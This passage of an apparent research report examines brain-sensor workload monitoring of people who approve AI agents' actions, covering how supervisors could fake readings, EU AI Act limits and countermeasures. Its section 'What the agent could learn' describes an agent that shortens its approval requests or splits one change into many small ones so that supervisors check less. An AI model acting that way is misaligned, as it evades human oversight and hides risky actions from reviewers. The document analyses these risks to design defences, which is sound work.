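Trying to look calm may raise the measured workload instead. Kanatschnig and colleagues asked 24 volleyball novices to control a bar on a screen. For half of them, the bar rose when their frontal theta fell. This group tended to have higher theta during training than the other half, who saw prerecorded feedback. The researchers suspect that trying to control theta required the kind of mental control that raises it. This explanation is plausible, but the study had only 12 people in each group, too few to establish it firmly.

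There is also weak evidence that people can learn to raise theta, which would make them look busier. *Long-term improvements in executive functions after frontal-midline theta neurofeedback* reports an eight-session experiment with 58 adults. The trained group raised theta more than the control group only after the researchers left out people who had not responded to the training.

A supervisor may find it easier to game the calibration than the live readings. Making little effort in the hard run, or doing mental arithmetic during the easy one, could leave the decoder unable to tell the two apart. Checking answers during calibration would catch some of this, but a person can put extra effort into an easy task and still get every answer right.

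These experiments show what people can do, but supervisors might behave differently at work. The volunteers had nothing to gain from deceiving a monitor, and most were not doing a demanding job at the same time. A supervisor who concentrates on their breathing to look calm has less attention left for the approval request.

### What the company does with the readings

Supervisors may want to look busy or calm, depending on the consequences of each reading. If a high reading gets them a quiet half-hour, they may want to look busy. If the company pays by the number of requests reviewed, or treats overload as a sign of poor performance, they will want to look calm. Fear of blame for a bad approval could push them either way, since others could take a high reading as a sign that they should have stopped, or a low one as a sign that they had no excuse.

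A company could reduce these incentives by keeping the readings away from managers and deleting them after a few minutes. It could also let people take breaks without needing a high reading. Some information would still get out, because colleagues would notice if they kept receiving one person's held requests.

The EU's AI Act also limits what employers can do. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat EEG and eye tracking as biometric data, so a workload sensor isn't exempt just because it doesn't analyse faces. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

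| What the system infers | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Outside the ban, because the Act treats it as a physical state. The example is detecting tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. |
| Anxiety or boredom at work | Banned, unless stress or poor concentration creates a specific danger |
| Interest and attention of students | Banned in education |
| Mental workload | Not mentioned |

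It is debatable whether mental workload counts as an emotion under the EU AI Act. It is quite different from the Act's examples, such as anger, shame and amusement, but the Commission says that "emotion" should have a wide meaning, and its own examples come close to what a gate would detect. An underload alarm, for instance, largely detects boredom. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds only a thin line between emotion and fatigue, and doubts that biometric data alone can separate them. A company that called its system a fatigue detector would therefore still have to show that the system detects fatigue and not stress.

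The safety exception would not cover most of the approvals discussed so far, because the Commission limits it to protecting life and health and excludes protecting property from theft or fraud. If the ban applies to workload sensors, a company could not use the exception to justify sensors meant to prevent a mistaken payment or a lost database. It would have a better case if the agent controlled dangerous machinery or handled chemicals.

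Even then, the monitoring must be strictly necessary, and the employer must consider whether something less intrusive would work. Counting the requests a supervisor has answered, or checking whether they looked at the payment amount, is less intrusive than recording their brain activity. The employer may not reuse the data to assess performance, so supervisors who trust the company to obey this rule should have one less reason to fake calm. The Commission also warns that continuous monitoring with wearable devices can increase stress at work, so the headset could add to the problem it is supposed to detect.

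Emotion-recognition systems that fall outside the ban count as high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The ban already applies. Data-protection law also applies. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data-protection authority ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices, partly because employees are in a weak position to object.

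### What the agent could learn

An agent could learn to keep the workload reading low while its supervisor checks less. This is an inference from how developers train agents, not an experimental finding.

Suppose training gives an agent 10 points for each finished task and takes away 1 point for every minute it waits. A request with a full record of the agent's work takes effort to read, so the gate holds it for ten minutes 40% of the time. A one-line request is easy to read, so the gate imposes the same delay only 10% of the time. The average reward is 6 points with the full record and 9 with the single line, so training favours the single line. The agent can learn this from the delays alone, without access to the brain signals or any intention to deceive.

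Choosing the review screen with the lowest workload reading would be dangerous. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the reviewers who saw the least information gave the lowest workload ratings and approved the most unsafe requests. If a sensor measured the same effort, its lowest reading would come from the screen with the most unsafe approvals.

Timing could have a similar effect. An agent might learn to split one large change into a dozen small requests and spread them over an hour, so that no single request took much effort and the supervisor never saw the whole change. Spacing requests out also prevents overload, so to tell whether it is helping, the company has to measure what share of dangerous requests supervisors catch. If workload falls and that share holds steady, the agent has probably made the job easier, but if both fall, it may have made the requests easier to approve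 without thinking.

Like other machine-learning systems, EEG classifiers may be vulnerable to deliberate interference. The company should therefore protect the sensor and its software as carefully as the approval system.

### Defences and their limits

| Risk | Defence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Light, caffeine or muscle tension distorts the reading | Add a second kind of signal, such as how the supervisor handles requests | Quiet periods provide few requests to judge by |
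| Tiredness or giving up looks like calm | Spot-check decisions, partly with planted requests | A few checks a day may find the problem too late |
| The supervisor fakes calm | Let the sensor only add checks | The sensor gives no protection while the supervisor looks calm |
| The supervisor fakes overload | Offer breaks that don't depend on the reading | People may still want to pass on difficult requests |
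| The agent learns to keep the reading low | Hide the readings from the agent and fix the format of its requests | The agent can still learn from delays |

A second signal helps only if it fails for different reasons. In the Army study, fatigue raised alpha and shrank the pupils, and a workload decoder could mistake both for signs of calm, so adding a pupil camera to an EEG headset would not reliably detect an exhausted supervisor. Heart rate is not a fully independent check on faking either, because when Meissner and colleagues' volunteers changed their pupil size, their heart rates changed too.

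Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more overload, as does waiting for a second alarm from one sensor. Acting on an alarm from either sensor catches more overload but causes more false alarms. For example, if each sensor is right 75% of the time, their errors are independent, and a supervisor is overloaded 10% of the time, acting on either alarm detects 94% of overload, but only 19% of the alarms are real.

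Spot checks can use real approvals as well as planted requests. For example, the company could have a colleague recheck 5% of approvals. If the supervisor has wrongly approved ten requests and the colleague recognises every mistake they see, there is a 40% chance of catching at least one. The colleague has to see each request before the action runs, or the check will only reveal damage already done.

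Hiding the readings from the agent helps, but the agent can still infer from a hold that the reading was probably high. The company could make every high-risk action wait ten minutes, whatever the reading, so that a short hold would look the same as no hold, but this would also delay harmless actions. Developers could leave waiting time out of the agent's reward, but an agent that isn't penalised for delays may learn to work slowly. Separate software could write the approval request from the agent's logs, which would stop the agent from choosing persuasive or incomplete wording but not from choosing when to ask.

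If the sensor can only add checks, keeping its reading low does not loosen the approval rules, but the company might loosen other safeguards because it has the sensor. A manager who trusts the sensor to catch overload may give each supervisor eight agents instead of five, or stop sending irreversible actions to a second reviewer. A falsely low reading would then do more harm than having no sensor, even though the software only added checks.
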